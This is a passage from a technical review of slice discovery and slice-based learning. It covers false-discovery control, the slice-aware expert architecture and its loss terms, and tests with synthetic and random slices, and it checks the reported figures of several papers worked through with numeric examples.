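*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied the simplified Domino to the enlarged-heart model from the previous section. The researchers fitted 15 groups on one set of X-rays and measured the model's accuracy for each group on the test images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across predefined groups. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining images.

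However, the wider range comes mostly from a single group, which had an accuracy of 0.61. The model called almost every heart in this group enlarged (98% sensitivity, 2% specificity), so its accuracy there is almost the same as its precision. Its sensitivity and specificity across the whole test set imply a similar precision, about 58%. The clustering used the model's predictions, so it seems to have grouped images that the model called positive, rather than a kind of patient or image on which the model does unusually badly.

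This group was also the only one with a significantly different AUC, 0.67. AUC tends to fall in any group of images with similar model scores, because the group lacks the easy comparisons between high and low scores. Among the other groups, the lowest accuracy was 0.76, not far below the lowest for a predefined group. The researchers repeated the search with features from a medical model and got different groups, but the worst again had an accuracy of 0.61 and consisted mostly of positive predictions.

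Other groups were more informative. Many separated frontal from side views, or patients with medical devices from those without. The group with an accuracy of 0.76 contained many images showing pacemakers, which the standard patient records did not list. Some groups matched no recorded attribute, so a specialist would have to examine the images to find out what they share.

### False discoveries

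Because an automatic search may test thousands of slices, chance alone can produce many false alarms. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on every kind of input, and an engineer tests 1,000 slices of 100 inputs each. The number of errors in a slice follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. The probability of at least 19 errors is 0.0046, so about five slices will score below 82% even though the model has no weak slice. If the slices do not overlap, the worst will typically score 79% or 80%.

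The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and an overall threshold of 5%, a slice would need at least 24 errors to be flagged, which means an accuracy of 76% or lower. This makes false alarms unlikely but misses most real problems of moderate size. A slice with a true accuracy of 80%, ten points below the rest, would be flagged only 19% of the time.

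Slice Finder uses a more flexible rule called α-investing. The search starts with a budget for false discoveries, spends some of it on each test and earns some back with each discovery. The rule is meant to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected total number of discoveries. Slice Finder tests large slices with large effects first because they are the most likely to yield discoveries and replenish the budget.

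Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, estimate the effect of chance from the data. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. It then works as follows:

1. For each property, compute the difference in error rate between discovery questions with the property and those without it.
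2. Create decoys by randomly shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has the same group sizes as the real property but no real connection to the errors.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which chance would explain no more than an estimated 10% of the properties that pass.
4. Check the selected properties on the holdout set. The difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

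If there are L real properties and K decoys, and R real properties and D decoys exceed a threshold, the estimated share of false discoveries is:

(L/K) × D / R

For example, suppose there are 41 properties and 100 decoys, and five properties and one decoy exceed the threshold. The estimate is then 41/100 × 1/5, or about 8%.

Repantis and colleagues tested the procedure on answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The first test had 160 questions about linked tables, and the team made some of the questions harder by requiring three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of the harder questions wrong and 7.5% of the others. Six of the ten properties passed both stages. Five of those involved the longer chain of lookups, and the sixth was having the relevant rows late in the tables, which went with fewer errors.

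Repantis and colleagues tested properties on two public benchmarks, and none passed. They tested seven on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 41 on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents. On the same answers, SliceLine returned a LongBench slice with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of LongBench, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one of these differences exceeded a decoy threshold, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 in the holdout set.

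Nothing passed, but the samples were small, so this is weak evidence that the model has no failing slices. In simulations, JANUS detected a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be roughly 36 to 47 points, depending on the test, for JANUS to detect it about 80% of the time. The decoys also didn't improve on existing statistics. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, selected the same six properties in the first test and none in the others. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout check. Using more decoys narrowed this gap. The holdout set is the part most worth copying because it reduced false reports with both methods.

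### Turning a discovered slice into a slicing function

A slicing function has to decide whether a new input belongs to a slice without knowing the correct answer. A slice from Slice Finder or SliceLine is already a rule of this kind. If a model does badly on people with doctorates, for example, the slicing function is a single line of code, provided that new inputs record education. Images often lack such recorded attributes, so another program would have to supply them.

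Clustering methods need an extra step to become slicing functions, which assign unlabelled inputs to slices. The simplified Domino leaves out the correct labels so that it can assign unlabelled X-rays to groups. Yu and colleagues train a small network to recognise the examples that MCSD selected. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues build is already a slicing function. CB-SLICE forms its slices only from misclassified examples, but a slicing function must also cover the inputs in a slice that the model gets right.

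A slicing function can have a good Precision@10 and still be inaccurate, because the metric counts only ten examples. On Waterbirds, 72% of Domino's ten most typical examples belonged to the known slice, but only 17% of all the examples in its matching slices did. For CB-SLICE, the figures were 78% and 70%. Slice-based learning tolerates some errors in slicing functions, but a function that is wrong about five in six of the inputs it selects may describe a different slice.

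### Retraining on discovered slices

Three studies retrained models after slice discovery by changing the training data or the weight of each example. None added a component for each slice.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool for examining object detectors, which locate objects in images. The tool clusters false alarms and missed objects, and a language model describes each cluster. Three experts used it to examine a person detector and saved eight slices, such as people in boats and people inside vehicles. One expert noticed a slice with horses that the clustering had missed.

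The team then collected training images that resembled these slices and trained the detector on them for one more pass. Mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over different cut-offs, rose from 0.754 to 0.788 when they chose images by their features and to 0.785 when they matched images to the slice descriptions. Another pass over the original training data lowered it to 0.727, so focusing on the slices worked better than training for longer. But a single extra pass could shift the result by almost three points, about as much as the reported gain. The researchers also seem to have measured the gain on the same images in which the experts found the slices, which could favour the retrained models.

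In the chest X-ray study, the researchers suspected that pacemakers misled the model. They retrained it with Group DRO, the reweighting method from the face-image audit, using membership in the pacemaker-rich group in place of pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could be due to chance.

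Yu and colleagues ran the most convincing test, because they compared adding data from discovered slices with adding random data. They used their method, MCSD, on a collection of celebrity photographs and found that a model for recognising blond hair often failed on blond men. They then added photographs of blond men and images from a second discovered slice to the training data, and retrained the model three times. Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% after adding the same number of random photographs. On chest X-rays, it rose from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% for random additions. Overall accuracy did not fall in either case.

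The photographs already had labels for sex and hair colour, so the team could immediately find more blond men. An engineer who discovers an unfamiliar slice may have to collect and label new examples before trying the same remedy.

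## How a slice-aware model works

Slice-based learning changes the structure of the model, unlike adding photographs of blond men to the training data. For each slicing function, the design by Chen and colleagues adds a few layers that learn to recognise the slice and make predictions within it.

### Slicing functions

Chen and colleagues write the two slicing functions for night scenes and bicycles as code that returns true or false, roughly like this:

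```python
def sf_night(image):
    return average(image.pixels.intensity) < 0.3

def sf_bike(image):
    return "bike" in object_detector(image)
```

Both functions make mistakes. A tunnel at noon may count as night, a brightly lit street at midnight may not, and the detector will miss some bicycles.

Functions for text can be even cruder. For CoLA, where a model judges whether sentences are grammatical, Chen and colleagues wrote 11 functions, most of which search for a string of letters. The one meant to find the word "or" also returns true for sentences containing "for" or "doctor". For RTE, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they wrote a function to find negations. The printed version compares single letters with a list of whole words, so it never returns true. They presumably ran a different version, since they report results for that slice. Counting how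 many inputs a function selects would reveal this kind of error. They left out slices for "why" and "how" because CoLA had too few examples of them, and split a long list of prepositions because it would have covered much of RTE.

A slicing function supplies the training target for the slice indicator and determines which examples train the slice expert. It doesn't supply the labels for the main task, so the method can tolerate some slicing errors. If a function wrongly places a daytime image in the night slice, the night expert trains on an irrelevant image, but that image keeps its correct label.

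Random errors mainly make the indicator less certain. If a function mislabels 20% of inputs at random, the best possible indicator gives a membership probability of 80% inside the slice and 20% outside it. If the function mislabels 40%, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and membership has little influence on the model's answer. With systematic errors, the indicator can learn that the word "for" triggers the function, and the slice then includes sentences the engineer didn't intend to include.

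The finished model uses indicators instead of slicing functions, because Chen and colleagues assume that a function may be too slow to run on every new input, or may need private data that is no longer available. The bicycle detector, for example, can run once over the training images, and its indicator then replaces it. But the indicator uses only the backbone's features. If a slicing function selects patients by a field in their hospital records, the indicator can recognise those patients only if that field correlates with something in the X-ray.

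Slicing functions are also useful without the extra layers because they let an engineer score each slice separately. According to *Using data slices*, Snorkel AI's guide to a commercial data platform, users can apply slicing functions for analysis and debugging but cannot train a model directly on a slice.

### The six components

For a yes-or-no task, several parts of the model produce logits. A logit is a score that converts to a probability through the formula 1/(1 + e^−logit), so a logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. An input passes through the model in six steps:

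1. The backbone turns the input into a feature vector z. It can be any neural network. Chen and colleagues used BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, for text and the smaller ResNet-18 for images.
2. For each slice, a slice indicator computes a membership logit qᵢ from z.
3. For each slice, a slice expert multiplies z by its own matrix to produce a vector rᵢ.
4. A slice prediction head, which all the experts share, turns each rᵢ into a prediction logit pᵢ for the main task.
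5. An attention step gives each expert a weight aᵢ and adds up the weighted vectors. The sum is the slice-aware representation z′.
6. A final prediction head, which is a single linear layer, computes the model's answer from z′.

The model also has a base slice for the general case. This slice contains every input and has its own indicator and expert, so a model with k slicing functions has k + 1 experts. Because the experts share one prediction head, any difference between the slices must come from the experts' own matrices.

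The attention weights depend on how likely the input is to belong to each slice and on how confident each expert is:

a = softmax(Q + |P|)

Q is the list of membership logits, and |P| is the list of prediction logits without their signs. Dropping the sign turns a prediction into a measure of confidence, because logits of 4 and −4 represent equal confidence in "yes" and "no". Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1.

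Since e raised to a logit gives the odds, the formula makes each expert's weight proportional to the odds that the input belongs to its slice, multiplied by the expert's odds for its predicted answer.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model has two slices and the base slice, and that one input produces the following logits.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Base slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership logit | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
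| Prediction logit | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Membership logit plus confidence | 3.5 | −0.8 | 3.4 |
| e to that power | 33.1 | 0.45 | 30.0 |
| Attention weight | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The input probably belongs to slice 1 (88%) and probably not to slice 2 (27%). The slice 1 expert gives "yes" a probability of 82%, and the base expert gives it 60%. These two experts receive almost all of the weight.

Suppose both prediction heads are linear and have the same weights. The final logit is then the weighted average of the prediction logits, 0.52 × 1.5 + 0.01 × (−0.2) + 0.47 × 0.4, or about 0.97, which corresponds to a 72% probability of "yes". In a real model the two heads have different weights, so the final logit may differ from this average.

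If the prediction logit of slice 2 changes from −0.2 to 5 and everything else stays the same, the weights become 0.28, 0.46 and 0.25. The slice 2 expert now gets the largest weight, even though the input probably does not belong to slice 2. This happens because the expert's confidence in its prediction, at odds of 148 to 1, outweighs the membership odds of about 1 to 2.7.

This can help when the input belongs to slice 2 but the indicator has missed it, because a confident expert can still influence the answer. According to Chen and colleagues, a confident expert can make up for a noisy indicator, and an expert that predicts poorly can still contribute useful features if its indicator is reliable.

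But the same behaviour is a risk if the indicator is right. If the prediction logit were −5, the weights would stay the same, because they do not depend on its sign, but the final logit in the simplified example would fall from 0.97 to −1.80. The model's answer would switch from "yes" to "no", mostly because of an expert for the wrong slice. A more certain indicator would prevent this. With a membership logit of −6 (a probability of 0.2%), the same expert would get a weight of only 0.006.

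### Three losses

The model is trained to minimize the sum of three losses. Each uses cross-entropy (CE), the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. In the formulas, λᵢ is 1 if slicing function i selects the example and 0 otherwise, and y is the correct answer to the main task.

- Indicator loss: ℓ_ind = Σᵢ CE(qᵢ, λᵢ). This trains each indicator to reproduce its slicing function.
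- Expert loss: ℓ_pred = Σᵢ λᵢ CE(pᵢ, y). The factor λᵢ removes every example outside the slice, so each expert trains only on its own slice.
- Base loss: ℓ_base = CE(f(z′), y), where f is the final prediction head. This trains the model's actual answer on all examples.

Suppose the input in the table is a training example whose correct answer is "yes", and it belongs to slice 1 and the base slice. The indicator loss is 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.49. The expert loss is 0.20 for slice 1 plus 0.51 for the base slice, which makes 0.71; slice 2 contributes nothing. The final logit is 0.97, which gives a base loss of 0.32. The total loss is 1.52.

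Confidence can also mislead because the expert loss never penalises the slice 2 expert for a wrong answer outside slice 2. The expert's confidence there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. The base loss partly corrects this. In the example with a prediction logit of −5, the base loss rises from 0.32 to 1.95, so reducing it during training tends to lower that expert's influence. This helps only with the kinds of input that occur in the training data. On a new kind of input, an irrelevant expert could still give a confident answer.

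The membership target for the base slice is always "yes", so if its indicator trains like the others, the indicator's loss keeps pushing its logit upwards, though ever more weakly. If that logit rose from 3 to 6 in the original example, the base expert would get 95% of the weight and the slice 1 expert only 5%. The base loss has to counteract this upward push wherever the slice expert gives better answers.

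All three losses have equal weight. A conference reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues questioned this and asked whether every part of the design was necessary. Chen and colleagues later added a test on synthetic data, in which using membership and confidence together gave a better overall score than using either alone. Equal weighting also means that recognising slices can dominate the training of the backbone as the number of slices grows. With 11 slices and the base slice, the indicator loss has 12 terms for every example, while the base loss has one.

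Another reviewer doubted the paper's description of the experts as learning residuals, meaning the differences between a slice and the general case. A residual is normally a correction added to an existing output. Here the weights add up to 1, so any weight a slice expert gains comes from the other experts, including the base expert. The reviewer also pointed out that the original feature vector z reaches the final answer only through the experts, and asked whether the model could lose useful features if the experts' vectors are shorter than z.

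### Alternatives to slice experts

The most direct alternative is to train a separate model for each slice. Each model can learn its own rule without interference from the rest of the data, but it has fewer examples to learn from. Chen and colleagues had 7,200 training sentences for CoLA, so a slice with 2% of them would have 144 sentences to train a model with 110 million parameters. Someone must also decide which model handles each new input, which is harder when slices overlap.

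**A mixture of experts** settles this with a gating network, which learns how much weight to give each model's prediction. For comparison, Chen and colleagues built one with a full copy of the network for every slice. In large language models, the term now usually refers to a layer containing many small subnetworks, where a learned router chooses a few of them for each piece of text, without anyone defining slices for them in advance.

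In **hard parameter sharing**, by contrast, all slices use the same backbone, and each slice has its own output layer that trains only on examples from that slice. Training these layers is meant to make the backbone learn features that help with the slices. But the model doesn't combine the slice outputs into one answer, so any benefit has to come through the shared features. Chen and colleagues also tested a manual version, multiplying the losses of weak slices by 2, 20, 50 or 100 and searching for the best setting.

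Slice-based learning takes its shared backbone from hard parameter sharing and its weighted combination from the mixture of experts. A reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues described it as very similar to a mixture of experts built on shared features instead of the raw input, with fewer parameters as its main advantage. This describes the mechanics fairly, but in slice-based learning an engineer defines which data each expert covers, while an ordinary mixture of experts can learn this division from the data.

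Overlapping slices are easier to handle this way, because an input can have a high membership logit for several slices at once. For an image of a cyclist at night, the model blends the night expert with the cyclist expert. A blend may not be enough if such images need a rule that neither expert has learned. The engineer can then write a third slicing function that returns true only when both of the others do.

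### Counting the parameters

BERT-base's feature vector has 768 numbers. If an expert's vector is the same length, the expert's matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 parameters, about 0.5% of the backbone's 110 million. The indicator adds another 769.

Chen and colleagues give higher but inconsistent figures. In the text, they put the increase at 7% for each additional slice with BERT and 5% with ResNet, but their results table lists total increases of 10% to 12%. The comparison below counts one full-size matrix for each slicing function and one for the base slice. For ResNet-18, it assumes 512 features and 11.7 million parameters. CyDet tests cyclist detection in video from a car.

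| Task | Slicing functions | One expert, calculated | All experts, calculated | Per slice, in the text | Total, in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 11 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 7% | 12% |
| RTE | 10 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 7% | 10% |
| CyDet | 9 | 2.2% | 22% | 5% | 10% |

An increase of 7% per slice would come to 77% for the 11 CoLA slices, so the text and the table cannot both be right. For the language tasks, the 7% is close to the calculated total for all the experts and may be a total mislabeled as a per-slice figure. That does not explain the 5% for CyDet, which is well below the calculated total. The totals in the table amount to roughly 1% per slice on all three tasks.

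The table's figures for other designs have similar problems. It lists a 100% increase for the mixture of experts, which is one extra copy of the backbone, but 11 slices need 11 copies, or 1.21 billion parameters. A slice-aware model would need about 117 million by the calculation above. The table also lists the same 12% increase for hard parameter sharing as for slice-based learning. An ordinary output layer for a yes-or-no task has only 769 parameters, so Chen and colleagues presumably gave the hard parameter sharing baseline larger layers to make the comparison even.

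Despite these discrepancies, slice experts add far fewer parameters than copies of the backbone would. They also save computation, because the backbone runs only once per input, however many slices there are. But the experts' total size grows with the number of slices, and 187 full-size experts would together have more parameters than BERT-base. Shortening each expert's vector to 128 numbers would reduce that total to about 17% of the backbone's parameters.

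Much of a full-size matrix is also redundant on a yes-or-no task. The expert and the final prediction head are both linear. If the shared head is linear too, an expert affects the model's answer through only two numbers, its prediction logit and its contribution to the final logit. Each is a weighted sum of the 768 features, so after training an engineer could replace the matrix with two lists of 768 weights and a few constants without changing the model's answers. The larger matrix may still make training easier.

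An expert adds a new linear rule on top of the backbone's features, which suits a slice that follows a different decision rule from the rest of the data. But if those features do not separate the classes within the slice, the expert cannot either, unless training also changes the backbone.

### The released code

The Stanford group released the method in Snorkel, an open-source library for building and managing training data. As in the paper, the code in Snorkel creates an indicator and a predictor for every slice, including the base slice, and replaces the original output layer with one that uses the combined result. But it computes the attention weights by multiplying membership and confidence instead of adding them:

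a = softmax(membership × confidence / τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the weight is spread across experts, and a lower value concentrates it on fewer of them. The code measures confidence differently from the paper. It uses the probability of the positive class, so an expert that is 99% sure of "no" has a confidence of 0.01. The GitHub user phihung quoted the relevant lines and asked why they use that probability. A maintainer replied that confidence means the size of the logit, which matches the paper but not the quoted lines.

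If membership is also a probability and τ is 1, the released formula gives weights of 0.41, 0.23 and 0.36 in the original worked example, while the paper's formula gives 0.52, 0.01 and 0.47. Raising the second prediction logit to 5 changes the released formula's weights only to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.34. The released formula is therefore much less sensitive to a single overconfident expert, but it also gives nearly a quarter of the weight to an expert that the paper's formula almost ignores, so results from the library may not match results from the published design.

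### More than two classes

The formula softmax(Q + |P|) works only if each expert produces a single prediction logit. With three classes, each expert produces three. A model with two slices and a base slice then has three membership logits in Q but nine prediction logits in P, so the two can't be added element by element.

It is hard to reduce each expert's logits to one confidence score when there are more than two classes. With three classes, adding 10 to every logit makes the logits larger but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the size of the logits no longer measures confidence. In reply to phihung, Snorkel's maintainers saw no fundamental obstacle but called it an open question how to interpret an expert's confidence across several classes. The score could be the probability of the most likely class or the gap between the two highest logits. For two classes, that gap equals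 the score from the original formula.

Researchers at Amazon published two other solutions in 2021. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Handling Long-Tail Queries with Slice-Aware Conversational Systems*, worked on the model that decides which application should handle a spoken request to a voice assistant. Their slicing functions select rare kinds of request, such as buying a book. They add a linear layer L that turns each expert's scores into a single number:

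a = softmax((Q + |L(P)|) / τ)

They also tried softmax(Q/τ), which leaves out the experts' scores. In the worked example, lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.1 in the formula with both terms would raise slice 1's weight from 0.52 to 0.73 and lower the base slice's weight from 0.47 to 0.27.

The linear layer makes the sizes match, but its output is not necessarily a measure of confidence. Suppose it multiplies the scores for three classes by 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 and adds the results. An expert with scores of 3, 1 and −1 gets 2.4. An expert with scores of −1, 1 and 3, which is equally certain but favours a different class, gets −1.6, or 1.6 in absolute value. Changing the multipliers does not solve this, because with three or more classes a linear layer treats all classes alike only if the multipliers are equal, and its output then depends only on the sum of the scores, which is unrelated to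 certainty. Training can still find multipliers that improve the final answer.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the model grows with every slice, since each needs its own indicator and expert. They used 20 slices for rare kinds of request plus a base slice, and say the added size could become a limitation with, for example, 200 slices.

### Mixture of attentions

The other solution comes from Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Slice-Aware Representations with Mixture of Attentions*. For tasks with several classes, it drops the experts' confidence altogether and adds a second attention mechanism that works directly from the backbone's features. In the notation used above, the slice-aware representation is:

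s = Rφ(Q) ⊙ Aφ(Aᵀz)

The first part, Rφ(Q), is the weighted sum of the expert vectors, which are the columns of R. The function φ, normally softmax, turns scores into weights. These weights depend only on the membership logits.

The second part uses a matrix A, whose columns are slice prototypes, one for each slice. Each prototype is a learned vector meant to represent a typical member of its slice. The product Aᵀz measures how well the input's features match each prototype, φ turns these matches into weights, and multiplying by A gives a weighted sum of the prototypes. The prototypes add few parameters, since each slice needs only one vector.

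The symbol ⊙ stands for either addition or multiplication, number by number. Suppose the features are (2, 0) and the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matches are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the second part is (0.88, 0.12). If the first part is (0.5, −1.0), addition gives (1.38, −0.88) and multiplication gives (0.44, −0.12). The two parts contribute independently under addition, whereas multiplication lets the prototypes scale the first part, here shrinking its second number from −1.0 to −0.12.

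Only the loss on the final answer trains the prototypes. The slicing functions train the indicators and select examples for the experts, but no term in the loss ties a particular column of A to a particular slice. The second set of weights may therefore reflect some other grouping of the inputs that helps with the task.

Wang and colleagues also tested versions that choose slices partly at random, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax. If wᵢ is the weight that softmax would give to slice i, the new weight is:

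pᵢ = exp((log wᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log wⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The random term is gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), where uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the random numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and the temperature is 1, the weights from the worked example change from 0.52, 0.01 and 0.47 to about 0.17, 0.00 and 0.83, so the base slice gets most of the weight on this draw.

In the soft version, the model uses these weights as they are. In the hard version, it gives all the weight to the slice with the highest value, here again the base slice. Over many draws, the hard version would choose the three slices about 52%, 1% and 47% of the time, and the model could still train in the usual way. If the sampling continued after training, the same input could get different answers at different times.

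Wang and colleagues plotted both sets of weights for a few requests to a voice assistant, with slices for short requests and for those containing "time" or "email". Both mechanisms generally gave the most weight to the right slice. For "write sms to our friends", both weighted the email slice heavily, although the request doesn't contain the word "email", which the slicing function looks for. Wang and colleagues suspect that BERT produces similar features for requests about text messages and emails.

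## Controlled tests: synthetic data and random slices

Attention weights show which experts a model relies on, but not whether those experts improve its answers. Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could define the slices. It is harder to tell whether an improvement depends on knowledge of the slices or would come from any set of extra components. The best evidence on that question comes from an experiment with random slices.

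### Two slices on a plane

The main synthetic task is to sort points on a plane into two classes. A straight line separates more than 95% of the points correctly. Chen and colleagues shifted the boundary slightly at two places along the line, and the points there form slices 1 and 2. These conditions are ideal for the method because each slice follows its own decision rule and a point's coordinates determine whether it belongs to a slice.

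All the models use the same small backbone design, which produces 13 features. One of the alternatives, data programming, combines unreliable heuristics by estimating how reliable each one is, without using the individual input's features. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Overall | Slice 1 | Slice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 96.56 | 52.94 | 68.75 |
| Data programming | 96.88 | 44.12 | 43.75 |
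| Hard parameter sharing | 96.72 | 50.00 | 75.00 |
| Mixture of experts | 98.48 | 88.24 | 87.50 |
| Slice-based learning | 97.92 | 91.18 | 81.25 |

Two of the paper's claims about this table are wrong. Chen and colleagues write that slice-based learning gains an average of 38.2 points over the plain model across the two slices, but 38.2 is the gain on slice 1 alone. The gain on slice 2 is 12.5, so the average is 25.4. They also write that the method comes within an average of 6.25 points of the mixture of experts, but that is the gap on slice 2. On slice 1, slice-based learning is ahead by 2.9 points, so the average gap is only 1.7. The first error overstates the method's performance and the second understates it, so both look accidental. The reported overall gain of 1.36 points is correct.

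The slices were also probably tiny. All five scores for slice 1 are multiples of 1/34, and all five for slice 2 are multiples of 1/16, which would fit slices of 34 and 16 test points. Ordinary F1 scores would have different denominators for different methods, so these are probably micro-averaged F1 scores, which pool the counts for both classes and equal accuracy. The overall scores are likewise multiples of 1/1,250, which would fit a test set of 1,250 points.

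On that reading, the plain model got 29 of the 50 slice points right, while slice-based learning and the mixture of experts each got 44. The gain on slice 1, from 18 to 31 of 34 points, is too large to be chance. The gain on slice 2, two points out of 16, could easily be chance. Slice-based learning also got two more points right than the plain model outside the slices.

Hard parameter sharing classified 29 slice points correctly, no more than the plain model, although it had the same slicing functions. This supports the attention step, because on this task the slicing functions were not enough without a way to combine what the model had learned about the slices.

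The table does not show whether a larger plain model would have learned the two exceptions by itself. The plain model has no layers beyond the backbone and its output, so it is smaller than the slice-aware one. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of features and found that slice-based learning beat hard parameter sharing on both slices at a given size, but both of those models use slice information, so this comparison does not test a larger plain model.

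One reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues thought it generous to present results from a single toy dataset as key properties of the method. Another suggested adding a third slice to the data without writing a slicing function for it. If that slice improved as much as the other two, knowledge of the slices could not be the reason for the gains. The published paper does not include this test.

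### Membership and confidence

In a second synthetic dataset, Chen and colleagues placed four slices of random size and shape at random locations. They compared four ways of weighting the experts: equally, by membership alone, by confidence alone, and by both, as in the full method.

| Weighting | Overall F1 | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 57.1 | 68.6 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
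| Membership | 78.1 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 76.4 | 78.6 |
| Confidence | 79.3 | 61.1 | 69.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Both | 82.7 | 66.7 | 77.4 | 89.1 | 66.7 |

Compared with equal weights, weighting by membership raises the overall score by 1.0 point and weighting by confidence raises it by 2.2, but using both raises it by 5.6. The full method scores highest on the first three slices. On slice 4 it scores lowest, 12 points below either signal alone and 5 below equal weights. Chen and colleagues say it performs most consistently across slices, which is true only in the sense that its lowest slice score is higher than any other version's. Its scores are more spread out than those of equal or confidence weighting.

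The paper doesn't explain the failure on slice 4. A confident expert for the wrong slice could have caused it, but chance can't be ruled out because the paper reports neither the slice sizes nor the variation between runs.

The evidence for combining the signals is weaker on real data. Wang and colleagues compared membership alone with both signals on rare voice-assistant requests. With membership alone, accuracy on those requests was 1.35 points below the baseline's accuracy on all requests, and with both signals it was 1.36 points below. But their version passes the experts' scores through a linear layer whose output may not measure confidence, so the comparison does not directly test the original formula.

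### Noisy slicing functions

Chen and colleagues also tested how an indicator responds when its slicing function makes many mistakes. With 40% noise, the indicator gave relatively low probabilities to the noisy points. With 80% noise, it gave every point roughly the same probability, effectively ignoring the function.

They do not define these percentages. If the noise reversed 80% of the function's answers, the function would still carry information, and the indicator should learn low probabilities inside the slice and high ones outside. The even probabilities suggest another kind of noise, such as random answers in place of correct ones.

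The larger gap is that the plots show only the indicator's output. A reviewer had asked how the model's performance changes as noise increases, but Chen and colleagues report no F1 scores for either condition. Even if the indicator ignores its slicing function, the expert still trains on the examples the function selects, which in the extreme case are chosen entirely at random. The expert can then still influence the model's answer.

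### Random slices in a response ranker

In *Slice-Aware Neural Ranking*, Penha and Hauff (2020) tested this extreme case on real data. Their models should rank a question's candidate responses with the relevant ones first. The baseline is BERT-base, fine-tuned to predict whether a response is relevant. They built two versions of this baseline with slice experts, one using designed slicing functions and the other using random ones.

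The designed functions select cases that earlier research suggested might be hard. Some select long questions, long conversations, particular topics or question types, such as "why" questions. Two others need to know which response is relevant, so they work only on labelled data. One selects questions that share few words with a relevant response, and the other selects questions whose relevant response closely resembles other candidates.

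The random version had ten slicing functions, each selecting a random half of the training data. Penha and Hauff chose ten because results levelled off at about that number in early tests. Results got worse only when each slice held less than about 20% of the data.

They measured performance with mean average precision (MAP). For each question, one goes down the ranking and, at every relevant response, computes the share of responses so far that are relevant. The average of these shares is the question's average precision:

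AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k), summed over the ranks k that hold a relevant response

Here R is the number of relevant responses and P(k) is the share of the top k that are relevant. If the relevant responses are in first and fourth place, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. MAP is the mean of the average precision over all questions, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Penha and Hauff used four datasets. MSDialog and MANtIS test how well a model chooses the next response in a conversation, Quora tests how well it finds similar questions, and ANTIQUE contains questions that ask for more than a fact. The table shows the mean test MAP over five training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

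| Dataset | Plain BERT | Random slices | Designed slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE | 0.850 (0.015) | 0.877 (0.005) | 0.883 (0.005) |
| MANtIS | 0.684 (0.006) | 0.690 (0.014) | 0.689 (0.022) |
| MSDialog | 0.830 (0.002) | 0.840 (0.011) | 0.818 (0.010) |
| Quora | 0.819 (0.008) | 0.837 (0.004) | 0.840 (0.007) |

Random slices beat plain BERT on all four datasets, while designed slices beat it on three and fell below it on MSDialog. The average gain was 0.015 for random slices and 0.012 for designed ones. Penha and Hauff report an average improvement of 2% in their abstract. In relative terms, the gains in the table are 1.9% for random slices and 1.4% for designed ones.

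The designed slices looked better before the final test. On the validation data, which researchers use to make choices during development, they gained an average of 0.041, compared with 0.030 for random slices. On MSDialog, the model with designed slices beat plain BERT by 0.056 in validation but trailed it by 0.012 in the test.

Some of these differences are within the variation between runs. Penha and Hauff mark both gains on MANtIS as statistically significant, but each is smaller than its standard error across the five runs. They do not mark the gain from random slices on Quora as significant, although it is more than four times its standard error. Their test presumably compares individual questions instead of training runs, so it does not show whether a new run would give the same result. Judged by the variation between runs, the only clear overall difference between designed and random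 slices is on MSDialog, where random slices do better by 3.3 standard errors.

The slice scores are more favourable to the designed functions.

| Dataset | Average slice gain, random | Average slice gain, designed | Largest slice gain, random | Largest slice gain, designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.112 |
| MANtIS | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| MSDialog | 0.028 | −0.004 | 0.084 | 0.067 |
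| Quora | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.065 |

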